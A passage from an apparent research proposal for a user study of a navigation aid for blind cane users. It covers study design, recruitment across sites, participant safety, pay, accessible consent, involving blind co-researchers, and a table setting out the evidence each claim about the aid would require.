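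These designs work best when the effect of one aid disappears as soon as a person switches to the other. People may remember what they learned about an aid after they switch, so they should know which one they are using, under a neutral name such as "aid one". *Digital N‐of‐1 trials and their application in experimental physiology* explains that researchers can combine such results across people, but a few volunteers may still differ from the rest of the user group.

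Pooling participants from several cities is probably the best option. Gogate and colleagues reached 29 students by working with two schools for the blind. Three sites with eight cane users each would provide the 24 people this study needs, and a few extra would allow for dropouts. Each participant should use both versions, so that a difference between sites isn't mistaken for a difference between versions.

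### Safety, pay and blind co-researchers

Walking studies need staff whose only job is safety. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, one experimenter stayed close to the participant and intervened only to prevent danger, while another recorded data. The researchers didn't count these interventions as requests for help. In *NavGraph*, supervisors had to stop people 26 times during 40 walks, sometimes because a vehicle had entered the closed area or the wind had moved the markers the phone relied on. A new study will probably lose some data this way.

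Participants should stand still when they make forecasts, and planted errors should never lead them towards stairs or traffic. The researchers should also tell them beforehand that the aid will sometimes be wrong. This warning may make them more careful than usual, but withholding it would put them at risk.

Three visits of about two hours each are reasonable. Participants in *Navigation beyond Wayfinding* (2026) spent about three and a half hours with a guide robot in one study, and six people took part in the three-week robot study *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026). In *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026), Liu, Dua and colleagues paid blind and low-vision participants US$20 an hour to try an audio-haptic map. At that rate, three visits would cost about $120 per person. The researchers should also pay for travel, and they need to make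 consent forms and questionnaires accessible. In *Touvigation* (2026), a study of an aid for finding objects, researchers read these aloud and participants answered orally.

Blind co-researchers should help choose the features and the planted errors, since sighted researchers may leave out the lift chime without noticing. Liu, Dua and colleagues were all sighted, so they had a blind co-designer run pilot sessions and help revise the procedure. They left this person out of the main sample, and the study of Machine B should also exclude anyone who knows what it is testing. Co-researchers should be paid properly, and Kanchi and colleagues paid their two blind consultants $40 an hour.

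### What each claim requires

| Claim | Least evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Machine B uses cane users' vocabulary | Cane users use the same terms when they describe several halls before hearing the machine |
| It makes the same distinctions | In halls that separate edges from distance and size, its odd-one-out answers agree with cane users' answers about as well as they agree with one another, and clearly better than with other groups' answers |
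| It also connects places in the same way | Its detours match those that cane users take on foot, and a rival representation's detours match them less well |
| It also uses these distinctions and connections as they do | Removing an edge from its record changes its directions in the way that blocking the edge changes cane users' routes |
| The match makes it easier to predict | Stage one shows a match, and people forecast its instructions better than those of an equally competent version with a different representation, including in a new hall |
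| The match makes it easier to correct | Stage one shows a match, and more of people's corrections still work in a new hall than with the equally competent version |
| The match makes no worthwhile difference | Stage one shows a match, and the two versions pass an equivalence test with limits set in advance |
| Any of these claims holds for experienced cane users in general | The result recurs at several sites, with new participants and new halls |
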